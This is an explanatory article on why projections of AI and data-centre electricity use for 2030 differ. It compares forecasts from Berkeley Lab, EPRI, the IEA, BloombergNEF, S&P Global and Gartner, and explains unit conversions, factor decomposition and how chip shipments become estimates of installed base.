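# Why forecasts of AI electricity demand disagree

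## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers, storage drives and network switches, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centres have run websites, company databases and cloud software for decades. Since the early 2020s they have also run artificial intelligence (AI) on a large scale, and their electricity use has risen quickly. Power companies need to know how much further it will rise because power plants and transmission lines often take many years to plan and build, while a data centre can open in a few, according to the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry (EPRI (2026)). Reviews cited in *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet (2026)) found well over 100 studies of data-centre energy since 2007, nearly half of them from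 2024 or later. The studies' projections for 2030 differ by a factor of two or more, even for the United States alone.

An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in its chips. Its servers carry accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the best-known maker, but some large technology companies design their own accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Accelerators sit close together and draw a lot of power. One Nvidia system holds 72 GPUs in a single rack, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at peak as 65 households. Ordinary servers still far outnumber AI servers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026),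 a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), estimates that the United States had 30.9 million servers in operation in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators.

AI servers do two kinds of work. Training builds a model by processing very large amounts of data, and it keeps many accelerators busy together for long stretches. Inference runs the finished model whenever a user or another program sends a request, so it rises and falls with demand, and its servers do little for part of the day. Two data centres with identical equipment can therefore use quite different amounts of electricity.

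### Power, energy and capacity

Forecasters publish in two units. Power, in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment. Energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), is the amount it uses over a period, usually a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load that held steady at 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh. Hence:

average power (GW) = annual energy (TWh) ÷ 8.76

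Forecasters' estimates of recent electricity use by data centres are fairly close. For the United States in 2024, Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh, an average of 22 GW and 4.7% of the country's electricity. EPRI's estimate is 177 to 192 TWh and the IEA's is 183 TWh, according to Mytton's comparison of the main sources, *AI data center energy in 2026*. For the world in 2025, the IEA estimates 485 TWh, an average of 55 GW. The technology research company Gartner (2026) estimates 447 TWh, 8% less.

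"Capacity" is also measured in gigawatts, but the word has several meanings. Smith and colleagues distinguish a facility's nameplate capacity from its interconnection capacity. Nameplate capacity is the IT load (servers, storage and network equipment) that the facility's electrical systems can serve. Interconnection capacity is the most power the facility has asked the grid to supply, which includes power for cooling and other systems, plus a margin. The facility load, which is what the whole site draws, falls between the two.

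Suppose that the computing equipment in a data centre can draw 100 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt). Cooling and conversion losses add 30 MW at full load, so the site can draw 130 MW. To leave a margin, the owner arranges a grid connection of 160 MW. Over the year some servers sit idle and one hall is still half empty, so the site draws 80 MW on average and uses 0.7 TWh in total. A journalist could correctly call this an 80, 100, 130 or 160 MW data centre.

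Real sites also use less power than their grid connections allow. Smith and colleagues take average use to be around 50% of interconnection capacity, which they attribute to maintenance and extensive backup equipment, though they note that the figure is poorly documented. The IEA notes that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. EPRI expects new sites to take several years to reach full operation, with peak demand typically well below the stated maximum.

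### The projections for 2030

Most forecasts start from one of two kinds of evidence. Shipment-based forecasts estimate electricity use from the number of chips and servers sold. Smith and colleagues use this approach, as does the IEA's 2025 report, which according to Mytton extended an earlier version of the Berkeley Lab method to the whole world. Pipeline-based forecasts start from data centres that are under construction or planned, and assume that some share of them will open on time. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on EPRI's 2026 scenarios, uses this approach. BloombergNEF does too, applying historic build rates to a list of projects, as Latitude Media reported. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) summarizes BloombergNEF's forecast, which appeared in July.

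The last two forecasters are market-research firms. Gartner publishes a world total. 451 Research, a unit of S&P Global, tracks the power that the US grid supplies to data centres, and its latest forecast appears in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The IEA also has a newer world figure, which Stenlund reported in *Ny prognos* (2026) for the Swedish news site Realtid on 19 November.

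| Publisher | Date | Region | Projection for 2030 | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab: Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | All data centres, without cryptocurrency mining | Shipment-based |
| EPRI: Blanford and colleagues | February 2026 | US | 383–793 TWh | All data centres, with cryptocurrency mining | Pipeline-based |
| IEA, from Mytton | April 2025 | US | 426 TWh | All data centres | Shipment-based |
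| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | 118 GW | Installed capacity | Pipeline-based |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | US | 183 GW | Grid power for hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining centres, cooling included | Market tracking |
| IEA | 2026 | World | 950 TWh | All data centres | Update of the 2025 projection |
| IEA, from Stenlund | November 2026 | World | About 1,000 TWh | All data centres | New IEA forecast |
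| Gartner | June 2026 | World | Over 1,200 TWh; 290 GW | AI servers, conventional servers, cooling and other infrastructure | Totals by type of equipment |

The ranges in the table mean different things. EPRI's low and high ends are scenarios that differ in how many planned projects get built. Berkeley Lab's outer bounds come from setting every uncertain input to its lowest or its highest value at once. Smith and colleagues consider those combinations unlikely and offer them as a stress test. Neither range has a probability attached. The IEA's US figure of 426 TWh has no range.

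Forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. Forecasters have raised their numbers fast, so a projection from early 2025 tends to be lower than one from mid-2026, whatever its method. Gartner (2025) forecast in November 2025 that data centres would use 980 TWh worldwide in 2030. Seven months later Gartner's forecast had passed 1,200 TWh, although its estimate for 2025 had hardly changed. According to S&P Global's *Data center grid-power demand to rise 22% in 2025* (2025), 451 Research forecast 117 GW for the United States in June 2025 and 134 GW that September. In April 2026 it forecast 183 GW. BloombergNEF's 118 GW is 52% above its December forecast. The IEA's forecast has changed far less. It described its 950 TWh as close to the path in its 2025 report, and the November figure is only about 5% higher. BloombergNEF also updated its world outlook that month, but for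 a later year. Its *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of the world's electricity.

### Converting between gigawatts and terawatt-hours

The most misleading comparisons are between different forecasters' gigawatt figures, which can measure different things. Berkeley Lab's central projection of 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues divide that average by their assumed 50% use of interconnection capacity to get 148 GW of grid connections. EPRI's High scenario has more energy, 793 TWh, but a slide in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026), a presentation by an EPRI vice president, pairs it with only 94 GW. The slide does not label the 94 GW as an average or a peak, but it must be close to an average, because a constant 94 GW would use 823 TWh in a year,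 just 4% more than the scenario's total.

Berkeley Lab's central case is 18% lower in energy than EPRI's highest case, the High scenario, even though Berkeley Lab's 148 GW is more than 50% above EPRI's 94 GW. Average demand is 74 GW in the Berkeley Lab case and 91 GW in the EPRI case. At 50% use of interconnection capacity, those averages correspond to 148 GW and 181 GW of capacity. EPRI also gives 132 GW of nominal IT capacity for the High scenario, and Blanford and colleagues warn against reading announced nominal capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

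The same arithmetic applies, with less certainty, to forecasts given only in gigawatts. BloombergNEF expects data centres to take about 12% of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). That is nearly the same as the 11.8% in Berkeley Lab's central case, although the two forecasts differ by 30 GW in capacity. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because each forecaster divides by a different national total. Berkeley Lab's shares imply total US use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, and EPRI's High scenario implies roughly 4,650 TWh. EPRI's 790 TWh is therefore 17% of US electricity, while Berkeley Lab's larger upper bound of 843 TWh is only 15.3%. Depending on the total, BloombergNEF's 12% could mean anything from about 560 to 660 TWh, which would put average utilisation of its 118 GW between 54% and 64%.

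S&P Global's 183 GW cannot be an average, because a load that size running all year would use about 1,600 TWh, almost double the highest US figure in the table. The firm's starting point is 451 Research's count of about 51 GW of grid power for 2024. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centres drew 22 GW on average that year, or 43% of that count. If the proportion held until 2030, 183 GW would correspond to about 690 TWh, which would put the most alarming US capacity figure within a tenth of Berkeley Lab's central case. This is a loose estimate, because the two sources cover somewhat different sets of buildings and the proportion may well change.

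The same energy forecast can imply different capacities, depending on the load factor (average power divided by capacity). Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would need 185 GW of capacity at a load factor of 40%, 148 GW at 50% and 118 GW at 63%, so this one forecast can reproduce every US capacity figure in the table. The same capacity can also supply different amounts of energy. In one of the scenarios that Smith and colleagues ran, servers doing inference run harder and draw more power while idle, which raises consumption to 782 TWh with the same equipment and the same 148 GW of connections.

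Gartner gives figures in both terawatt-hours and gigawatts, so they can be used to check the 50% assumption. Its 447 TWh for 2025 is an average of 51 GW, against a stated power demand of 104 GW. For 2030, the average is about 137 GW, against 290 GW. Both ratios are slightly under one half. *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that the gigawatt figures are peak capacity, while the terawatt-hour figures are electricity drawn over the year. Half is therefore a reasonable assumption for interconnection or peak capacity, but a poor one for nominal IT capacity, where EPRI's 2030 scenarios imply something closer to 70 to 80%.

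Timing adds a smaller distortion, because capacity figures often refer to the end of a year, while energy use accumulates over the whole year. If capacity grows by 22% a year, as Smith and colleagues project, year-end capacity is about 10% higher than midyear capacity.

### Differences of scope

The simplest difference between the forecasts is whether they include cryptocurrency mining, which uses specialised machines to validate transactions and has nothing to do with AI. Berkeley Lab excludes it, while EPRI and S&P Global include it. The choice seems to have mattered little for 2024, since EPRI's estimate with mining reaches no higher than Berkeley Lab's without it, but some other difference between the estimates could have offset the effect of mining.

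The forecasts also appear to differ on whether they count the server rooms that ordinary companies run for themselves. EPRI covers both small and large sites. S&P Global's figure covers hyperscale centres (the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft), leased centres and mining halls, so it appears to leave these server rooms out.

On-site generation matters more, because many developers now plan their own gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. EPRI counts a data centre's demand wherever the power comes from, while S&P Global counts only power from the grid. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and a grid-only figure would miss whatever part of that never passes through the grid. S&P Global's forecast is nonetheless the highest in gigawatts, which is odd given its narrower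 definition. Berkeley Lab's 148 GW treats all consumption as though it needed a grid connection, so it would overstate demand on the grid if many sites generate their own power.

Readers most often confuse AI's electricity use with that of data centres as a whole. Every total in the table includes conventional computing, which still uses most of the electricity. EPRI attributes 15 to 25% of present US data-centre use to AI. For 2025, Gartner splits world data-centre use into 95 TWh for AI-optimized servers, 193 TWh for conventional servers and 159 TWh for cooling and other infrastructure. AI's share is 21% if one counts only its servers, or 33% (about 147 TWh) if one adds a proportional part of the infrastructure. The IEA instead counts AI-focused data centres, whose consumption it expects to triple between 2025 and 2030 while the total for all data centres doubles. These categories cover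 different things, and a claim about how much electricity AI will use may be based on any of them.

BloombergNEF has published a forecast of each type in a single report. Its base case covers all US data centres, and a second scenario uses expected sales of AI chips to set an upper bound on how much the pipeline could grow. The chip scenario covers only AI servers, yet its forecast for 2030 is 42 GW higher than the base case (Utility Dive, 2026). BloombergNEF attributes the base case's lower figure to energy constraints.

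Finally, some headline figures are additions and others are totals. An earlier Utility Dive article cited utilities that expected 90 GW of extra data-centre load by 2030, and the consultancy Grid Strategies, which thought 65 GW more likely. These figures can't be compared with 118 GW until existing data centres are included. BloombergNEF counted about 47 GW at the end of 2025, and adding that would bring the totals to roughly 137 GW and 112 GW. BloombergNEF's chip scenario has 207 GW of US capacity added between 2023 and 2033, which the 2026 Utility Dive article mistakenly reported as 207 GW of demand by 2033.

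### The gap that remains

US forecasts disagree even when they are all expressed in terawatt-hours, most clearly those from the IEA and Berkeley Lab. The IEA's 2025 report forecasts 426 TWh, while Berkeley Lab's 2026 report forecasts 649 TWh, which is 52% higher. Smith and colleagues say the two reports use broadly the same method, and attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship. Berkeley Lab also had much newer sales data, because its report came out fourteen months later.

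For the world, the IEA's November figure of about 1,000 TWh and Gartner's 1,200 TWh are only a fifth apart, but the IEA's figure is hard to square with Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States. If both are right, only 350 TWh is left for every other country in 2030. The IEA's statistics put data centre use outside the United States at roughly 220 TWh in 2024, so it would grow by about 60% in six years while American use more than tripled. That could happen, since so much of the investment is American, but the IEA's own 2025 projection had the United States at well under half of the world total. More likely, the IEA and Berkeley Lab disagree about the American build-out by perhaps 100 to 200 TWh, which is hard to see from the headline figures because one covers a country and the other the world.

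## How can AI's electricity use be split into factors?

Forecasters who share a method, as the IEA and Berkeley Lab do, disagree mainly because they put different numbers into it. One way to find out which numbers matter is to write each forecast as a product of the same few factors and then compare the factors. Climate researchers have worked this way for decades, using an identity that the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya published in 1990:

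CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Population, GDP and energy each appear once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so they cancel, and the equation reduces to emissions = emissions. It is still useful because statisticians publish all four factors, and the factors have changed very differently. According to Eeckhout's *Big Tech*, world population has grown by 143% since 1965 and GDP per person by 179%, while the energy used per dollar of GDP has halved and the carbon emitted per unit of energy has fallen by 16%. Multiplying the four changes (2.43 × 2.79 × 0.50 × 0.84) gives 2.8, so emissions nearly tripled despite a large gain in efficiency.

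### Counting chips

The same approach works for AI. The version closest to what shipment-based forecasters do, which can be called the hardware form, is:

E = N × P × f × PUE × 8,760 hours

E is AI's annual electricity use. N is the average number of accelerators in service, and P is the rated IT power per accelerator, including its share of the processors, memory and fans in the same server. The draw fraction, f, is average power divided by rated power, and PUE accounts for the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion.

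Forecast A, an invented example, has 10 million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each, which together could draw 15 GW. At a draw fraction of 0.6 they average 9 GW, and a PUE of 1.2 raises that to 10.8 GW for the whole site. Over a year (8,760 hours), the total is about 95 TWh.

Smith and colleagues follow these steps with more detail. They count servers by type instead of chips, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by a PUE. They also calculate the draw fraction from three other quantities:

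f = (share of rated power drawn at full work × utilization) + (share drawn when idle × (1 − utilization))

Pipeline-based forecasters can use the hardware form without counting chips, because a data centre's planned power takes the place of N × P. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimate each facility's electricity use by multiplying its power figure by a realization factor for the project's progress, a ramp factor for how full the site is, an annual load factor (average power as a share of that figure) and, where needed, a PUE. If a site takes three years to fill, the ramp factor is one third in the first year and two thirds in the second. They apply the PUE only when the power figure describes the IT load, since a figure for the whole site already includes cooling.

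### Counting computations

Other forecasters start from how much computing people will want. Their version, the service form, is:

E = C × e × PUE

C is the number of computations in a year, usually in FLOP, and e is the IT energy each one needs. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-factor version in a long-run model of the US economy and energy system. It multiplies FLOP by joules per FLOP, and includes cooling and other overheads in the joules per FLOP.

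The unit of service can be a prompt instead of a FLOP. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) uses a single request to Google's Gemini apps. Google's researchers added up the energy used by the accelerators, the processors and memory beside them, idle machines, and data-centre overhead, then divided the total by the number of prompts. Because the result already includes data-centre overhead, multiplying it by a PUE would count the cooling twice.

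The two forms describe the same electricity, and the link between them takes a few lines of algebra. Let R be the most computations that one accelerator can do in an hour, and u its utilization. Then:

C = N × R × u × 8,760

IT energy = N × P × f × 8,760

e = IT energy ÷ C = (P × f) ÷ (R × u)

Putting these expressions for C and e into the service form gives:

E = (N × R × u × 8,760) × (P × f) ÷ (R × u) × PUE = N × P × f × PUE × 8,760

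R and u multiply in C and divide in e, so they cancel. Utilization still has an indirect effect because it helps determine f. But the hardware form does not include R ÷ P at all. That ratio is the number of operations a chip can do per joule, which is what chip makers usually mean by energy efficiency.

### Why forecasters treat efficiency differently

Suppose a new generation of chips does twice as many computations for the same power. A shipment-based forecaster who expects the same number of sales still gets 95 TWh, with the chips doing twice as much computing. A usage-based forecaster who expects the same amount of computing halves the energy per computation, e, and gets 47 TWh, which implies that customers will buy or run about half as many chips. Both calculations are correct, but the forecasters disagree about whether the supply of chips or the demand for computing will stay the same.

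Smith and colleagues give a reason for holding the supply fixed. Their shipment data come from the market-research firm IDC, whose analysts forecast future high-end GPUs in units equivalent to a current Nvidia chip, the B300. The analysts define the unit by the number and size of its dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. They reason that the supply of dies currently limits the market and that power rises with die size, so a forecast of silicon is also a forecast of power. On that view, better chips change the amount of computing done but not the amount of electricity used.

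Kim and colleagues derive computing demand from economic growth and prices, and their electricity forecasts depend heavily on efficiency. With energy per FLOP fixed, their model projects that US AI data centres will use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. When they let performance double roughly every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity demand fell to levels they call implausibly low. The hardware form is probably more reliable for 2030, since buyers are currently taking all the high-end chips that manufacturers can make. It is unreliable for 2050 because nobody can forecast chip sales that far ahead.

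"Efficiency" can also mean a lower average power draw per server, which does belong in the hardware form because it reduces P × f. A chip that did more computing for the same power would not change P × f. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, assumes in one scenario that the average power draw of servers will fall by 10% every three years after 2040, on top of past trends. Total use still grows in that scenario because companies install more servers.

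Energy per computation depends on utilization as well as on the chip, because it contains the ratio f ÷ u, the share of rated power drawn divided by utilization. *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025) defines hardware as energy proportional when its energy per operation doesn't depend on utilization. Real servers only approach this, because they draw power while idle. Suppose a server draws 20% of its rated power when idle and 100% at full work, and its power rises linearly in between. It would draw 40% at a utilization of 25%, and 80% at a utilization of 75%. At the higher utilization it would do three times the work for twice the power, so each computation would take a third less energy.

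### Dividing the gap between two forecasts

Now add a second invented forecast, B, with higher values throughout. It comes to 307 TWh, which is 3.25 times as much as A. The ratio of the totals is the product of the ratios of the factors:

3.25 = 2 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.083

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the logarithm of 3.25 is the sum of the logarithms of the four ratios. Dividing each ratio's logarithm by the logarithm of 3.25 gives that factor's share of the gap.

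| Factor | Forecast A | Forecast B | B ÷ A | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in service | 10 million | 20 million | 2.00 | 0.693 | 59% |
| Rated power per chip | 1.5 kW | 1.8 kW | 1.20 | 0.182 | 15% |
| Draw fraction | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.223 | 19% |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.083 | 0.080 | 7% |
| Electricity use | 95 TWh | 307 TWh | 3.25 | 1.179 | 100% |

The more obvious method, changing one factor at a time, gives results that depend on which forecast one starts from. Doubling the chips in forecast A adds 95 TWh, or 44% of the 213 TWh gap. Halving the chips in forecast B removes 154 TWh, or 72% of the gap. The separate effects of all the factors add up to 68% of the gap when starting from A and 136% when starting from B, because each factor's effect depends on the size of the others. Logarithms give the same shares from either starting point, and those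 shares add up to 100%.

Percentage shares are harder to interpret when some factors raise the total and others lower it. By the same calculation, population accounts for 85% of the rise in carbon emissions since 1965 and GDP per person for 99%, while energy per dollar of GDP accounts for −67% and carbon per unit of energy for −17%. The shares add up to 100%, but the 99% for GDP per person doesn't mean that the other factors had almost no effect.

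When the total gap is zero, the shares have no meaning. For example, a forecast with 15 million chips and a draw fraction of 0.4, but otherwise like A, also comes to 95 TWh, so the two forecasts appear to agree even though one assumes 50% more chips. It is therefore better to compare the logarithms themselves, which here are +0.41 for chips and −0.41 for the draw fraction.

### Growth rates

The same rule applies to one forecast over time. If the factors change slowly, their yearly growth rates add up to the growth rate of the total. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, gives the example of energy-related carbon emissions since the mid-nineteenth century. Population grew by about 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy per dollar fell by 1% and carbon per unit of energy by 0.3%. These rates sum to 1.7% a year, which matches the growth in emissions.

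Adding the factors' percentage growth rates is inaccurate when they change as fast as they do in AI. If computing doubles in a year and the energy per computation falls by 30%, adding the percentages gives 70% growth in electricity use, but the correct figure is 40%, since 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Continuously compounded rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly ratios, add exactly (0.693 − 0.357 = 0.336, the logarithm of 1.4).

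Growth rates also let forecasters check a hardware forecast against demand. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that leading AI chips do about 30% more computations per joule each year. If that pace applied to all the chips in service, a forecaster who expected AI's electricity use to grow by 20% a year would also be expecting computing to grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Customers would have to want and pay for that much computing, a condition left unstated in forecasts built from chip sales.

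### Where the method can mislead

An identity is true by definition, so it can't show that any of its factors is right, and errors in two factors can offset each other. Kim and colleagues' coefficient works out at about 77 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, after they doubled it to match observed electricity use. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, uses about 0.7 picojoules per FLOP at full speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Idle time and cooling could explain only part of this hundredfold difference. The likelier reason is that the coefficient is based partly on a study of scientific supercomputers, which are ranked on arithmetic that is much more precise and uses much more energy. Since their electricity total matches observed use, their count of AI's operations must be far too low. The electricity projection may still be reasonable, but neither factor is reliable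 enough to use in another forecast.

The factors also affect one another. The IPCC warns that the four terms of the Kaya identity are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent. Stochastic Trend's *The Global Kaya Identity* (2014) notes that a 1% rise in income per person may raise emissions by less than 1%, because energy use per dollar tends to fall as people get richer. For AI, if companies install more chips than their customers need, the extra chips sit idle and the draw fraction falls. Some cooling and electrical losses continue when servers are less busy, so a low draw fraction tends to raise the PUE. Cheaper computation may also lead people to use more of it. The 59% in the table therefore describes how A and B differ, but it doesn't predict how much B's author would lower the forecast after accepting A's chip count, because that author might then expect the remaining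 chips to be busier.

Chip numbers and rated power are also hard to compare because "a chip" is not a stable unit. Smith and colleagues found that the number of accelerators forecast for 2030 fell by as much as half in recent datasets, while projected revenue rose substantially. They attribute this to a shift towards fewer, larger and more expensive units, and partly to changes in the unit that analysts count. If one forecaster counts a two-die package as one chip and another counts it as two, the table would show the first with half as many chips, each with twice the rated power. Multiplying the number of chips (N) by rated power per chip (P) before comparing forecasts removes this discrepancy.

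Real forecasts add up many types of server in many places, so an average of one factor gives the right total only if it is weighted correctly. Suppose that half of forecast A's 10 million chips have a rated power of 1 kW and a draw fraction of 0.4, and the other half 2 kW and 0.8. The simple averages are 1.5 kW and 0.6, as before, which gives 9 GW. The correct total is 10 GW, because the chips with the higher rated power also have the higher draw fraction. Weighting the draw fraction by rated power raises its average to 0.67, which gives the correct total.

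A weighted average can also change because the weights change, even if the value for each group stays the same. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of US data centres fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, mainly because a larger share of servers' energy use was in the types of data centre with the lowest PUEs.

The usual solution is the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), which calculates the contribution of each factor within each group and then adds up the groups:

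contribution of factor x = sum over groups of L × ln(x in B ÷ x in A)

where L = (E in B − E in A) ÷ ln(E in B ÷ E in A)

L is a kind of average of the group's electricity use in the two forecasts, so groups that use more electricity count for more. With only one group, the formula gives the same result as the table. L is 213 ÷ 1.179 = 181 TWh, and the chips contribute 181 × 0.693 = 125 TWh, or 59% of the gap. *LMDI decomposition approach* (Ang, 2015) traces the wider family of methods, index decomposition, to studies of industrial electricity use in the early 1980s. Researchers now also use it to compare different models' projections for the same year, and *Index decomposition analysis for comparing emission scenarios* (Ang and Goh, 2019) reviews these comparisons.

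LMDI can also mislead when analysts split a total into an overall quantity and each group's share of it. *The misinterpretation of structure effects of the LMDI* (Roux and Plank, 2022) gives an example of three industries that use the same energy per unit of output. One industry grows 90-fold and the other two grow fivefold. The change in the mix of industries has no effect on energy use, yet LMDI attributes 11% of the increase to it. An analysis of AI that used "total chips" and "share of chips doing inference" as separate factors could make the same error. Using the number of chips in each group instead avoids it.

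Many forecasters publish a total and only one or two of the factors behind it. An analyst can calculate a missing draw fraction by dividing the total by the other factors, but the result will also include any differences in scope, timing and definition between the forecasts.

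## How many AI chips will be running in 2030?

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in service, so forecasters estimate it from sales. They add up the chips that makers have shipped or expect to ship, then subtract those that owners will probably have switched off. Multiplying the result by rated power gives N × P in the hardware form.

### From shipments to an installed base

Smith and colleagues calculate the installed base one year at a time:

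installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

retirements this year = shipments L years ago

L is the service life, assumed to be five years for servers with accelerators. Servers shipped in 2025 are therefore all counted as retired in 2030, and the installed base at the end of that year consists of those shipped from 2026 to 2030.

IDC puts accelerator shipments at just over 7 million in 2024 and 19 million in 2030, which is growth of about 18% a year. These chips would fill about 1.5 million servers in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030. If server shipments grew at a steady rate between those years, the number still running at the end of 2030 would depend on how long servers stay in service.

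| Year shipped | Servers with accelerators shipped (millions) | Running at end of 2030, five-year life | Four-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1 | 2.1 | – | – |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | – |
| 2028 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2029 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2030 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Total | 15.9 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 11.2 |

Smith and colleagues' own figure for AI servers in 2030 is higher, at nearly 19 million. It probably includes servers built for AI work without accelerators, and shipments may also rise faster in the early years than the table allows. (The 19 million accelerators shipped in 2030 are a different quantity, chips sold in a single year.)

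The shipment data ended with the third quarter of 2025, before makers had sold any of the accelerated servers in the 2030 count. Four of the five yearly batches in that count are still in the future.

### How long do the chips last?

IDC and Omdia, another market-research firm, both report that AI servers typically last about five years. Some people in the industry think this is too long. Smith and colleagues cite an unnamed Google architect, who expected data-centre GPUs to last one to three years, and experts who describe high failure rates early in a chip's life. But Google has said that its eight-year-old TPUs are still in full use. An engineer who advised Smith and colleagues said that owners may move ageing servers from training to less demanding work, which would make them last longer.

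These reports could all be true, because the calculation needs only the chips' average lifespan. If a fifth of the chips failed after two years and the rest ran for six, the average would be 5.2 years. Smith and colleagues test an average of four years, which cuts the number of AI servers in 2030 to 16 million and total data-centre electricity use by 9%.

Shortening the service life by 20% removes only 13% of the servers in the table above, because the oldest batch is also the smallest. If annual shipments grew 2.5-fold every year, it would remove less than 2%. Service life therefore matters most in forecasts where sales growth slows.

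Smith and colleagues keep shipments the same in the four-year case because they reason that buyers already account for a chip's expected life when they order. But if chips wore out sooner than expected, many buyers would order replacements, and if makers had chips to sell, the installed base would shrink by less than they calculate. An owner with a fixed supply of power might also scrap working chips to make room for more efficient ones, which would shorten the average chip life without reducing the site's electricity use.

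### Why analysts count in B300s

IDC's analysts count GPUs in B300-equivalents, so they don't have to guess what Nvidia will be selling in 2030. If factories can make 20 million large dies in a year, Nvidia could sell them as 10 million GPUs with two dies each, or as 5 million GPUs with four dies each and about twice the power. The total rated power would be about the same either way. Smith and colleagues therefore hold the power of advanced GPUs at the B300's level after 2026, apart from a small allowance for extra memory, even though Nvidia has already published specifications for its next generation, Rubin.

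The method depends on power per unit of silicon staying constant, but it has been rising. London Economics International (2025), in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*, calculated that the power of AI chips rose from 0.49 watts per square millimetre in 2016 to 0.63 in 2024, or about 3% a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would raise the power of a B300-sized piece of silicon by 13% by 2030.

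### How firm are the shipment figures?

Analysts don't observe unit sales directly, so they divide estimated revenue by an average selling price for an assumed mix of products. They check the result against server makers' production plans, factory output and memory production. A small shift in the assumed mix can change the unit count a lot. Revenue of $100 billion implies 4 million chips at $25,000 each but only 2.5 million at $40,000. This is why IDC's unit forecasts could fall while its revenue forecasts rose.

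Orders give analysts some indication of chip numbers for the next six months to two years, but figures beyond that are much less certain. Counts of past shipments also get revised. IDC lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, which is the main reason Berkeley Lab's estimates for those years fell. In response, Smith and colleagues ran a scenario with 15% fewer accelerators, which lowers the 2030 total by 11%.

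Shipments are least certain for custom chips, which companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta design for their own data centres. Suppliers report their revenue from these chips as a single total, and the companies that use them rarely disclose how many they use. Omdia forecasts many more custom chips than IDC, though it may be including chips unrelated to AI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company disclosures, also counts more custom chips than IDC does. Its quarterly estimates add up to 2.2 million Google TPUs in 2024, while IDC's data imply only 1.9 million custom chips from all designers that year. But Epoch counts fewer GPUs, even though its count covers the whole world. It has 3.8 million from Nvidia and a few hundred thousand from its rival AMD, while IDC has about 5.1 million. IDC probably includes weaker GPUs that Epoch leaves out.

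These disagreements are smaller when measured in power than in number of chips. Google's most common TPU in 2024 had a rated power of 225 watts, compared with 700 watts for Nvidia's H100. The 1.5 million TPUs of that type have a combined rated power of about 0.3 GW, and the 2.7 million H100s and H200s have 1.9 GW. Raising custom-chip shipments by 15%, to bring them closer to Omdia's numbers, adds only 2% to Berkeley Lab's 2030 total.

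Smith and colleagues also assign every custom chip in the world to the United States, because they have no data on where the chips go. This is an overestimate, since Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands, among other places. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share held for custom chips, Smith and colleagues' US count would be almost 40% too high. But 72% of Epoch's larger world count for 2024 would still exceed IDC's total, so for that year the low world total and the high US share may roughly cancel.

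### Epoch's count and its growth rate

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. For Nvidia, where the evidence is best, Epoch combines reported revenue with the company's own statements about shipments. Its estimates for Amazon are the weakest and rely on indirect evidence. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that chips sold in the last two years make up most of the total.

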